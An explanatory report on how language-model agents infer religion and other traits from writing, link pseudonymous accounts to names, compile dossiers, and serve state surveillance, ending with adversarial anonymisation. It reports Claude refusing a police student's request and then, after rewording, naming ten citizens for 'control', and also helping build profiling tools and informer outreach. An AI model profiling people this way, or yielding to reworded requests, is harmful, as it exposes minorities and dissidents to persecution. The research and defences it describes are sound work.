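In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the texts, named the traits and scored each guess separately. Someone who wants to know about a particular person can now leave more of that work to an agent, a language model that can search the web or open a page and then choose its next step based on the result. An agent can find the person's writing itself and use what it found on one page to interpret the next.

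Keeping notes matters because the cues to a trait may be years apart. Suppose someone mentions a Catholic school in 2017, a quarrel with their mother over a christening in 2021, and long Sunday bike rides ever since. None of these posts reveals much, but an agent that has noted all three could conclude that the writer grew up Catholic and left the Church. The agent also has to interpret contradictions, such as a "wife" in one post and an "ex" in a later one, which could mean a divorce, a joke or two people sharing an account. Notes can also preserve mistakes, so if the agent wrongly records early on that the writer is a practising Catholic, the error may affect how it reads everything afterwards.

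### A team of agents

AutoProfiler, the program presented in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, doesn't need to be told which traits to look for. It divides the work among four agents, modelled on how police profile unknown offenders. The Retriever collects a person's posts in batches. The Extractor infers personal details from them, and the Summarizer merges these into the profile and resolves duplicates and contradictions. The Strategist decides what to do next and when to stop.

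The researchers first ran AutoProfiler with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of about 36,000 words each. After the researchers dropped the least confident 2% of the results, the profiles averaged 86 details per person. Reddit has no record of who its users really are, so two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 details and counted one as correct only if both agreed. They judged correct every detail in the sample that AutoProfiler had given a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5.

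That perfect score is weak evidence, because the two judges could only check whether the posts supported the detail. If a lapsed Muslim had posted the message about lunch and the moon, and AutoProfiler had answered "Muslim", both judges might well have agreed. They were also judging their own program. Some of the reported figures are also odd. Fewer than one detail in 1,000 had the lowest confidence score, so a sample of 1,000 can hardly have produced the 85% accuracy reported for that score.

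A second test used 220 Twitter accounts of public figures, academics and doctoral students, whose details could be checked elsewhere. The researchers masked the names of people, places and organisations in the tweets. Of the details GPT-4 inferred, 86% were correct for public figures, 88% for academics and 90% for doctoral students. The last two percentages are more reliable because the researchers checked those details against homepages and professional profiles. For public figures, another copy of GPT-4 checked the details using its stored knowledge, and could easily have made the same mistakes.

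The Twitter test also shows what the division of labour adds. The researchers gave GPT-4 the profiles of public figures, told it that each person was well known and asked it to name them.

| Agents at work | Public figures named correctly | Cost per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor only | 72% | $0.23 | 7 seconds |
| Extractor and Strategist | 77% | $0.27 | 9 seconds |
| Extractor, Strategist and Retriever | 84% | $0.37 | 15 seconds |
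| All four | 92% | $0.59 | 30 seconds |

GPT-4 had read about these people during training, so it would be far less likely to recognise an ordinary person from a profile. But every row used the same tweets, and the extra steps still raised the score by 20 points. The researchers estimate that a person would need about an hour to do the same job, which makes AutoProfiler 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper.

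AutoProfiler did better than the single prompt from Staab and colleagues on all eight attributes of SynthPAI's synthetic users. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 74% to 95% for occupation and from 69% to 81% for age, but only from 93% to 94% for sex. When the researchers replaced a tenth of each user's comments with other people's, accuracy fell only slightly. But a stranger's comments are probably easier to discount than a real person's jokes, lies and changes of mind.

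These results don't show how well AutoProfiler infers religion or political opinion. SynthPAI doesn't label either trait, and the Reddit and Twitter scores combine all kinds of detail.

### Attaching a name to an account

Many people who write under a pseudonym seem to hold back identifying details when they share sensitive ones. In AutoProfiler's Reddit profiles, users who revealed more sensitive details tended to reveal fewer identifying ones. This protects them only as long as nobody connects the account to their name.

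To see how hard it would be to identify users by name, the researchers searched LinkedIn for the ten with the most identifying Reddit profiles. They narrowed each user down to fewer than five candidates. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender left only one candidate. That user's Reddit profile also included their marital status and a past family trauma, which the researchers could now link to a name and an employer.

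Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this step on more people. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised these users' posts and removed direct identifiers such as names and web addresses. An agent with web access then tried to identify the users. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly and mostly abstained on the rest, for a recall of 67% at 90% precision. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was 25% to 52%, at a precision of 72% to 90%.

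For larger numbers of accounts, Lermen and colleagues built a program that compares each account with a fixed set of candidates and abstains if no match is convincing enough. At a precision of 99%, meaning one in a hundred reported matches was wrong, it linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. Matching people across Reddit's film forums was much harder. At the same precision, the program found only 2.8% of the true matches, though the older method found none. A third dataset split Reddit users' histories by date, so the program had to match each person's earlier posts to their later ones.

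Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide, since the people in their tests had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They argue that the rate of wrong matches should carry over to real cases. Even if it does, the precision may not, because the tests assumed that every account had a match among the candidates.

The reported figures imply that the program matched about 46 in 10,000 accounts to the wrong person. Suppose it made wrong matches at the same rate for 10,000 pseudonymous accounts, only 100 of which belonged to someone on the candidate list. It would name about 45 of those 100 correctly and attach a wrong name to about 46 accounts, so about half of its matches would be wrong.

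Their most realistic test used interviews that Anthropic had conducted with 125 scientists and published with some details removed. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists had talked about their past research. It proposed names for 11 of them, and the team judged nine to be right, although they could not be certain.

Linking an account to a name lets people act on a guess about the user's traits. An employer could then sack someone believed to be gay, relatives could disown someone believed to have left Islam, and the police could act on the guess too, even if it is wrong. If the link is right 90% of the time and the trait 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, both are right only 72% of the time. In some of the other cases, the person named will have had nothing to do with the account.

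Inferred traits can also help to find the name of an account's owner. In a town of 50,000 people with 1,000 Muslims, knowing that the owner is Muslim rules out 98% of the residents, while knowing that the owner is not Muslim rules out only 2%. Members of small minorities are therefore easier to identify from the same number of correct guesses.

### Starting from a name

Someone who already knows a person's name can search for everything else about them. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that does this using only sources anyone can query online, including social media, public registers and commercial databases, some of which search leaked data. The subjects had volunteered to be investigated.

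For a direct comparison, the researchers hired three professional investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI, and spent about four hours on each case.

| | Professional investigators | Agent, smaller budget | Agent, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 55% | 55% | 78% |
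| Average cost per person investigated | $284 | $16 | $70 |

The agent matched the investigators at about one eighteenth of the cost. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, on a Russian security news site, that it also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators got right. But the test was small, with only seven people and three investigators, and the investigators had to work online, without the interviews and visits that are part of their normal work.

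Religion and politics are not among the subjects named in accounts of the test. The paper's abstract describes questions about family, relationships and location, and Antipov adds other biographical details. The 78% is therefore evidence that an agent can find facts about a person's life, but the agent may be much better or worse at working out what that person believes.

Paleka and colleagues also had the agent write full dossiers on about 140 volunteers. These averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 each. The 89 people who read theirs and completed a questionnaire rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. They estimated that a person would have needed a median of 30 hours to produce the same dossier, and about 80% found at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to discover. One dossier revealed an affair by showing that two relationships had overlapped.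 Another gave the home address of a volunteer who was sure it appeared nowhere online.

The volunteers were better judges than researchers reading someone else's posts because they knew the truth about themselves. But a single rating for 12,800 words gives only an overall impression, and 97% of the volunteers found at least one error. In a closer check of 20 people's dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be settled. The agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. More seriously, it accused another volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. Readers are likely to believe a false statement after confirming many true ones in the same dossier.

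The dossiers also exposed people who had not volunteered. One included health information about a relative, who was in a psychiatric institution. The agent could find this without the relative posting anything.

One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false information online. The volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a research paper, changed their birth year and home town on social media, and altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. By comparing sources, the agent detected that someone was deliberately planting false information, and it noted this in its dossier. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking on her used 5% more of the budget. This was a single trial, so decoys may work in other cases, but a few false details are a poor defence against a program that compares sources. In the questionnaire, 42% of participants thought AI assistants should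 usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help.

### What a phone adds

A phone, like a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, already holds much of the data an agent would otherwise have to collect. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, tested what a model could infer from that data. They built an app, Priva-See, which 465 people installed. With the user's permission, the app read contacts, calendar entries, the phone's current location, ten photographs and, on iPhones, reminders. Language models then guessed at sensitive characteristics and gave reasons, and the participants rated the results.

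Radway and colleagues conclude that the app could often make accurate and invasive inferences about the participants and the people around them. That conclusion covers sensitive characteristics in general, so it doesn't show how well the models inferred religion. A separate step also picked out the highest-scoring inferences, and the rest may have been less accurate.

A contact list could reveal someone's religion. Priva-See kept each contact's name, area code and organisation, because people often use the organisation field to note how they know someone, for instance "Tinder" for a date. Several contacts saved under the name of one parish would suggest that the phone's owner goes there, even if the owner never writes about religion. These entries would suggest the same about the contacts, who never installed the app.

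Radway and colleagues think their results understate the risk, since companies have far more computing power and could analyze more than ten photographs. After seeing the inferences, participants became less willing to share such data. Few people would expect that letting an app read their contacts could reveal their religion.

### Whether cost was the real protection

Paleka and colleagues argue that the effort of investigating people has always protected privacy online, because the average person was never worth it. Lermen and colleagues call this protection practical obscurity. The information was available, but collecting and connecting it took skilled work that was worthwhile for only a few targets.

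Thirty hours of work at the investigators' average rate costs $2,160, compared with about $100 for one of the agent's dossiers. Profiling a city of a million people would cost about $2.2 billion with investigators and $100 million with the agent. Running AutoProfiler on everyone's tweets, at 59 cents a person, would cost about $590,000. Its profiles would be much less detailed, but someone looking for members of one religion has little use for the other 12,000 words in the agent's dossier.

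One objection is that profiling ordinary people was cheap long before language models could do it. Radway and colleagues recount that in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned the data company Gravy Analytics for collecting and selling people's locations, even where they had not consented. The data came from about a billion devices and included visits to places of worship. For people in that dataset, the cost of profiling was already too low to keep their religion private. But a record of visits can't distinguish a worshipper from an electrician working in the building, while a few posts by the same person, read by an agent, might. The claim that agents made profiling cheap therefore holds better for what people write than for where they go.

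Cost was not the only obstacle. Even at $70 a person, the agent failed to answer 22% of the questions correctly, and Lermen and colleagues could link very few accounts across the film forums. AutoProfiler can do little with people who hardly post. Spending more won't reveal someone's religion if neither they nor anyone around them has left a trace of it online.

Checking for errors also costs money. Reading a 12,800-word dossier takes about an hour, and checking it takes longer. An employer that could be sued over a false claim has to pay for this work, which limits how many people it can profile. Somebody who wants to intimidate a religious minority can skip the checking and accept that some of the victims will be misidentified.

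The strongest evidence against the claim would be if agents stayed cheap for several years and the number of ordinary people being profiled didn't rise. That would mean a lack of interest or fear of the law must have protected them all along. These studies can't settle the question because they measured what agents can do, not how often people use them to profile others. At least one company seems to expect demand. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the facial-recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that takes a face match and searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

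## Use by repressive states and other governments

A government that wanted to use trait inference against a minority would have to collect people's posts, sort the writers by religion, ethnicity or opinion, match their accounts to names, and act on the result. Published cases show governments or their contractors doing each of these things, often with help from a language model, but none clearly shows the whole sequence, from a model inferring a hidden trait from ordinary writing to officials acting on that inference.

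| Step | Documented | Proposed or claimed, but unconfirmed | Feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting posts | A probable contractor copied chats from more than 100 WhatsApp groups | A "probe" to scan six platforms for ethnic, religious and political content | Access to people's private chatbot conversations |
| Sorting the writers | A surveillance company had Claude label people's political leanings | Chinese police teams using their own models to profile critics | Finding converts and hidden believers |
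| Matching to records | Iranian case files listed beliefs beside national ID numbers | A system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records | Hong Kong's planned "AI City Brain" tracking individuals |
| Acting | An attempt to recruit informers in Syria | Arrests and harassment described by a ChatGPT user linked to the police | Arrests based only on a model's guess |

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which investigate people who misuse their models. They can read what an official or contractor typed into ChatGPT or Claude, but they usually can't see what that person did next. They see nothing if a police force runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Each company also chooses which cases to publish.

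### Sorting people without language models

Police in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, were sorting people by ethnicity before chatbots existed. In the summer of 2019, Vera Zhou, a student from a Muslim minority, scanned her ID at a shopping-mall checkpoint and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded, and the guards pulled her aside. The check didn't require anyone to read what she had written. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) recounts that she usually claimed to have left her ID at home and acted like a wealthy student from the Han majority, but forgot to do so this time.

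The police in Xinjiang had a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers used with it and reported in 2019 that it singled out 36 types of people. They included people who avoided using their front door, used too much electricity or enthusiastically collected money for a mosque. These cues come from behaviour rather than text, and most are very weak evidence of anything.

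Government purchasing records show how widely officials have tried to buy such systems, but they are poor evidence of how well the systems worked. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020, and found that coordination between the systems was partial at best and their effectiveness uncertain. A newer study by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group in Washington, covers more than 346,000 records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) lists some of the terms found in that study, including an alarm for identifying "Non-Han Persons" and "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons" for the authorities to watch. The "five poisons" are the Communist Party's name for groups it treats as threats to its existence, including ethnic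 and religious minorities and democracy activists.

### Collecting posts

OpenAI's cases mostly involve users who asked ChatGPT to help plan, advertise or report on surveillance. OpenAI did not find its own models doing the monitoring.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who wrote sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool would read posts on platforms such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit, look for calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that embassies and intelligence agents had received the results. OpenAI could not verify any of this.

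Another account in the group debugged code that seemed to belong to the tool. The model listed most often in the code for the analysis was Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's small open-weight model. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI models and does not know whether anyone used it. Llama-3.1-8B would be a weak choice for guessing people's opinions, since it barely beat chance on single Reddit comments in the party test by Lee and colleagues. Finding an invitation to a demonstration is much easier, because the invitation is in the text and does not have to be inferred.

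In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning a user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), the user described a tool that could scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used it. The user also described the tool as searching for content rather than classifying the people who posted it. A program that collects posts about Islam will find posts by believers, but also by journalists, former Muslims and people who hate Muslims, so someone would still have to work out which writers were Muslim.

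A second user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people in this category were travelling. The user did not define "high-risk" or ask ChatGPT to build anything, and OpenAI does not know what technology the system would have used. Because the proposal relied on these records rather than anyone's writing, it is more like the checkpoint that stopped Vera Zhou than the tests of trait inference described so far.

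OpenAI considered the activity it reported that month the work of individual users, not evidence that whole institutions had adopted its models. A later case suggests some institutions were using other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for campaigns against critics at home and abroad. One report claimed that 300 people worked on such operations in a single province. The user also mentioned AI for monitoring and profiling, and claimed that teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open-weight models that the teams could run themselves.

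OpenAI could not confirm the claim about the models. It did find online traces of several other operations the user described, including a fake obituary for a living dissident, so the user probably did know about the campaigns.

The most recent case, in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), involves accounts that mainly produced comments and cartoons about American trade policy. Their users also asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would automatically collect "harmful" information posted by "key persons", analyse their videos and send risk alerts. The procurement records also use the term "key persons", and the users' other requests resembled police work, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, with no ideas for collecting it. A system like this starts from a list of people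 the authorities already watch, so it would not need to infer who they are.

### Sorting the writers

The clearest case of trait inference for surveillance is described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An account, banned in June 2026, was being used to build a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic links the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a company that appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean seller of surveillance tools.

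The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. For each poster, Claude had to return a location, a political leaning and one of six groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), and rate its confidence in each. The system also sorted Iranians abroad into supporters and opponents of their government. Its briefings were in formal Arabic and styled like a government report, so the intended customers were probably Gulf states. Anthropic banned the account while the platform was still a pilot and found no evidence that the later stages were used on real targets.

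Nobody has published how accurate these labels were. Anthropic does not say how many posts the system had for each person, and accuracy depends heavily on that number. When Pagan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer people's party from single short posts, it did no better than giving the same answer for everyone. Posts selected for their political content would be easier. But an official who received a table of leanings and confidence ratings could not tell which kind of post it was based on.

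A second Anthropic case comes closer to the full sequence. Someone whose aims matched those of Chinese state security, and who may have been a contractor, used Claude to find informers among people in Syria with possible access to Uyghur units of the new Syrian army. The operator copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into structured data, including profiles of people who might be easy to recruit because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment with their cause. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted approaches in Syrian dialect, some of which offered payment for information, and translated the replies as they arrived.

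Disillusionment is a political opinion, and a member of an armed group has good reason to hide it. Anthropic does not say whether people complained openly in the chats or Claude inferred their doubts from smaller signs. If Claude inferred them, this would be a case of a model guessing a protected trait and an agent of the state acting on the guess.

Both operators used languages that large commercial models handle well. Speakers of Uyghur and Tibetan have had some protection because most models, including DeepSeek's, don't handle those languages well enough to monitor them effectively. But Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that the Chinese government is paying to develop systems that analyse public sentiment in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and is already testing some of them. Their stated purpose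 is to monitor and control communication in text, audio and video. China also wants to use them on speakers of these languages in countries that take part in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

According to Tibetan Review, a government-backed laboratory at Minzu University of China plays a key role in this work, and China announced a Tibetan language model in late 2025. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, a 2026 Global Issues interview about the institute's research, says that the monitoring platforms scan Tibetan and Uyghur material for cultural advocacy, dissent and religious activity.

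Such a platform hardly needs to infer ethnicity, because someone who writes in Uyghur is very probably Uyghur. Much of the religious activity it finds will also be explicit, such as an invitation to prayers. The platform will let officials search conversations in languages they can't read. Once a model can process Tibetan well enough to find a banned prayer meeting, it could also detect less obvious signs of devotion, but none of these sources shows that the authorities have tried this.

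### Matching accounts to people and acting

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian security units that supplied data to a shared case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman contained their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab marked "action". One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It also used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

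Anthropic does not say how the beliefs got into the files. They could have come from informers, interrogations or the person's own posts. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but often helped build software to support it, including a tool that turned phone numbers into identities. A second tool, a browser extension disguised as a utility for prayer times, collected users' identities from social networks. Installing the extension also gave the unit a fairly good indication of a user's religion.

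In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. A language model can write a dossier on any phone number, and the component that does this no longer requires a warrant, a change the operator requested. Anthropic does not list religion or ethnicity among the platform's features, but the intelligence service could ask a language model to infer either from people's text messages.

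Banning the consultant did not stop the platform, because it runs a different model on the service's own computers. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on other users who switched to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

Anthropic found that a student at a Chinese police academy had asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after the student reworded the request, it named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for a coercive talk, or closely watching their movements and messages. Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten. A Chinese municipal police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database,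 and a state security bureau turned its own routine into a manual on using AI.

The user in OpenAI's February 2026 case said that police had arrested and interrogated a young woman suspected of posting a tweet in favour of Taiwan. The user also said that officers could make false accusations about suspects to their employers or landlords, or put up posters in their home towns. OpenAI could not confirm most of these accounts. They concern people whom the police suspected because of something they had openly posted, so no model had to infer their opinions.

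Other uses are feared but not yet documented. Hong Kong's government announced in September 2026 that it would build an "AI City Brain" to combine data from its departments in real time. A senior official said it was not meant to surveil individuals. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) objects that the plan includes police-led systems, and that combining so much data would let the authorities infer patterns in people's behaviour. In mainland China, a law on ethnic unity that took effect in mid-2026 forbids parents from teaching children ideas "not conducive to" unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a law that broad. Their prediction is reasonable, but it is not evidence that anyone is enforcing the law this way.

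### Monitoring in the United States

Democratic governments also read people's posts. Since 2019, the US State Department has asked most visa applicants to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. In June 2025 it told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public, saying that every visa decision is a national security decision. Press reports in March 2025 described another programme, in which the department used AI to search the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas.

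The government argues that a visa is a privilege, and that it has a duty to keep out people who support terrorism or threaten Jewish students. Three labour unions sued in October 2025, arguing that the government was searching the posts of people lawfully in the country for opinions it disliked, and that union members had become afraid to speak. In a related case in September 2025, a federal judge in Boston ruled that deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.

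A model that looks for support for Hamas must infer a student's political opinion unless the student has stated it. Likely cues include Arabic slogans, photographs from a march and grief for people killed in Gaza. Muslims and Arabs who oppose Hamas often share these cues, so they would probably make up most of the people the model wrongly labels as supporters.

Police have also used social media to follow protests. In 2020 the Intercept reported that Dataminr, a company that scans social media for breaking news, had alerted police forces to tweets about the marches that followed the killing of George Floyd. Dataminr described its service as news alerts. Although the alerts concerned events, a list of people who tweeted from a march also identifies some of the people who share an opinion.

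Targets are better protected when they can go to court. The unions could sue the US government, while the ten people on the Chinese student's list may never learn that the list existed. But companies based in democracies also supply governments whose targets have no such protection. S2T is probably one of these companies. Tatlow and Feng also report that a Hong Kong subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for supplying fingerprint and palm-print systems to the city's police.

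### What inference adds to registers and informers

Repressive states have identity registers, neighbourhood informers and decades of police files, so they may learn little by inferring traits from people's writing. Anthropic's evidence partly supports this, since in nearly every case it describes, the targets belonged to groups that the same governments had pursued for years. Klein told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing who governments target.

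In the case most concerned with religion, a Chinese operation used Claude to write dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. A cardinal's religion is already public. The operators wanted to know about each person's China-related activities, any scandals, and anything they could use as leverage, which their templates called "grab handles". They also collected floor plans of religious buildings. Claude saved them so much labour that, according to Anthropic, one office now does what once took many teams of analysts and produces thousands of investigations a month.

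At that volume, reducing the work each dossier takes can change who is worth investigating. The dossiers covered church leaders and also private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. Such people were easier to overlook when each file took an analyst days.

The objection is also weaker for people abroad. China has no register of who attends a Uyghur cultural evening in Turkey, and its neighbourhood informers can't watch every Tibetan family in Toronto. Online writing is often the easiest evidence to get about people in a diaspora, and a state can still put pressure on them through their relatives. The operator in the Syrian case looked for targets with family in Xinjiang, and only China's domestic security services could pressure those relatives. Anthropic also found an operator with links to Iran who built a program to profile hundreds of people in Israel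 and the Jewish diaspora. That program started from an existing list, so it added details about known people rather than finding new ones.

Converts and hidden believers are harder to assess. A register may record the religion or ethnic group someone was born into, but it won't show that they were secretly baptised last year or stopped praying in their twenties. A nearby informer may notice. Otherwise, the person's writing may be the only trace, and a state could in principle use inference to learn something it has no other way of knowing.

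No published case shows a state using a language model to infer religion or other protected traits from ordinary text, and the research on accuracy gives little reason to think it would be easy. The model that Zaman and Garimella tested on Indians' ChatGPT messages may have done no better than always answering "Hindu". Converts in danger would also try to leave fewer cues than study volunteers. Their most revealing writing may be questions they ask a chatbot but would never ask in public, but a state would first have to obtain those conversations. Human Rights in China notes that there is no evidence that the operators in Anthropic's cases had access to other users' chats.

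### Whether mistakes would make it useless

The other objection is that a state would be overwhelmed by false positives, because when a trait is rare, even a fairly accurate model is wrong about most of the people it labels as having it. A police force that wanted to arrest the leaders of an underground church could waste months investigating the wrong people.

Some evidence suggests that security services would struggle to infer protected traits from text. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, describe AI as a workaround for a fragmented security bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has not managed to unify, and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities. Deciding whether a post breaks a rule is usually easier than deciding what its writer privately believes. Yet Ryan and colleagues found from more than 100 job advertisements that online censorship in China,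 which has used AI on a huge scale for years, still depends on human reviewers for political and cultural judgement.

More of the labels would be right if an agency screened only people it already had reason to suspect, such as the members of a particular group chat, rather than everyone. It could also treat a label as a reason to look at someone's phone rather than as proof.

Errors in a language model's inferences may not deter a repressive state from using them. Police in Xinjiang investigated people for using too much electricity, which is far weaker evidence than most of what a language model could find in a year of someone's messages. The Washington Times (2025) reports that more than a million Uyghurs have been imprisoned, and detention on that scale suggests little concern about false positives. The US government declared in 2021 that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs,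 which China denies.

Mistakes may even help a government that wants to frighten a community, because people who can't tell what will get them flagged have to be careful about everything. Someone wrongly labeled as a believer faces the same interrogation or call to their employer as an actual believer. They may also find it harder to make this treatment stop, because they can't promise to give up services they never attended, as a believer could, and no document can prove that they don't pray.

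## Rewriting text so that it reveals less

Writers can't choose which models will read a post, but they can change it before publishing it. Most tools for this find and mask names, places, dates, email addresses and similar details. In the message about the moon from the first section, such a tool would mask the two dates but leave the skipped lunches, the moon and the cooking.

Masking leaves most cues in place because most cues are ordinary words. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a commenter who walked over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place to mask, but the shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there. Explicit statements are also hard to remove completely. In another of the paper's examples, the writer mentions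 being 9 when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. If a tool deletes only one of these details, the other still reveals the writer's age.

In a test on 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7% of the labelled traits from the original text, and still guessed 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure service had masked the text. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) found that on SynthPAI's synthetic comments, masking lowered the accuracy of a newer model, GLM-5, only from 62% to 61%. SynthPAI's characters were instructed not to state their traits, so Azure probably had little to mask.

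### Adversarial anonymisation

Staab and colleagues proposed using a model's ability to infer traits to hide them. One model plays the adversary, someone trying to profile the writer, and a second model edits the text. They work in a loop:

1. The adversary reads the text, guesses each trait the writer wants to hide and explains which words led to the guess.
2. The editor receives the text and the guesses, and removes or generalises those words.
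3. The adversary reads the new version, without seeing the earlier ones, and guesses again.
4. The loop ends when the adversary can no longer infer any of the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The original loop never checks whether the edited text still means the same thing. Later versions, including GRASP, add a step in which a model scores how readable the text is, how much of the meaning survives and whether the editor has made anything up. The user can then stop before the text loses too much of its meaning.

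The adversary's explanations make the editing much more effective. When GPT-4 edited the texts without them, five rounds hid less than two rounds of the full loop.

### One message through two rounds

This is how the loop might treat the invented message if its writer wanted to hide their religion:

> No lunch for me till the 19th, so I can cover the desk at noon if somebody takes my shift the morning after. Might be the 20th, depends on the moon. Mum has been cooking for days.

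In the first round, the adversary answers "Muslim" with a confidence of 5 out of 5, and points to the lunches, the moon and the cooking. The editor changes all three:

> I'm working through lunch till the 19th, so I can cover the desk at noon if somebody takes my shift the morning after. Might be the 20th, I'll know nearer the time. It's a family thing.

The moon has gone and the cooking has become "a family thing", but colleagues can still arrange the swap. The adversary again answers "Muslim", now with a confidence of 3. Birthdays and weddings rarely move by a day at short notice, whereas Eid, the feast at the end of Ramadan, often does. So the editor removes the dates and the family:

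> I can cover the desk at noon for the next two weeks if somebody takes one of my morning shifts after that. I'll confirm the day later.

The adversary now answers "unknown" and the loop ends. But the message was meant to tell people which shift needs cover, and it no longer does. The writer might sensibly prefer the first version and accept the risk.

The second version also leaves a cue, because a reader can work out from the message's date that the two weeks end at Eid. This is weak evidence, since people want a morning off for many reasons. It becomes much stronger if the writer makes a similar request about eleven days earlier each year, because the Islamic year is about that much shorter than the Gregorian year. An editor that works on one message at a time can't detect this pattern.

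### How much the loop hides

On the 426 Reddit profiles, the loop reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 86.7% to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. In a study where 50 participants rated rewritten synthetic comments, most raters found 93% of the loop's versions usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of Azure's masked versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loop scored 0.73 for keeping the original meaning and Azure scored 0.47, but the loop's score fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

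Editing can't eliminate all of the remaining 41.6%, because someone who guessed without seeing the text would still get the writer's sex right about half the time. Staab and colleagues describe a comment about shades of lipstick from which the loop had removed every reference to the writer's sex. GPT-4 still correctly guessed "female" from the topic.

Broad categories were much harder to hide than narrow ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the writer's city in 1.3% of cases where the label was a city, and the country in 46.1% of cases where the label was a country. An editor can hide that someone lives in Glendale by deleting a few words, but signs that the person is American are spread throughout the text. Religion is probably more like country in this respect, at least for people whose faith shapes their weekly routine.

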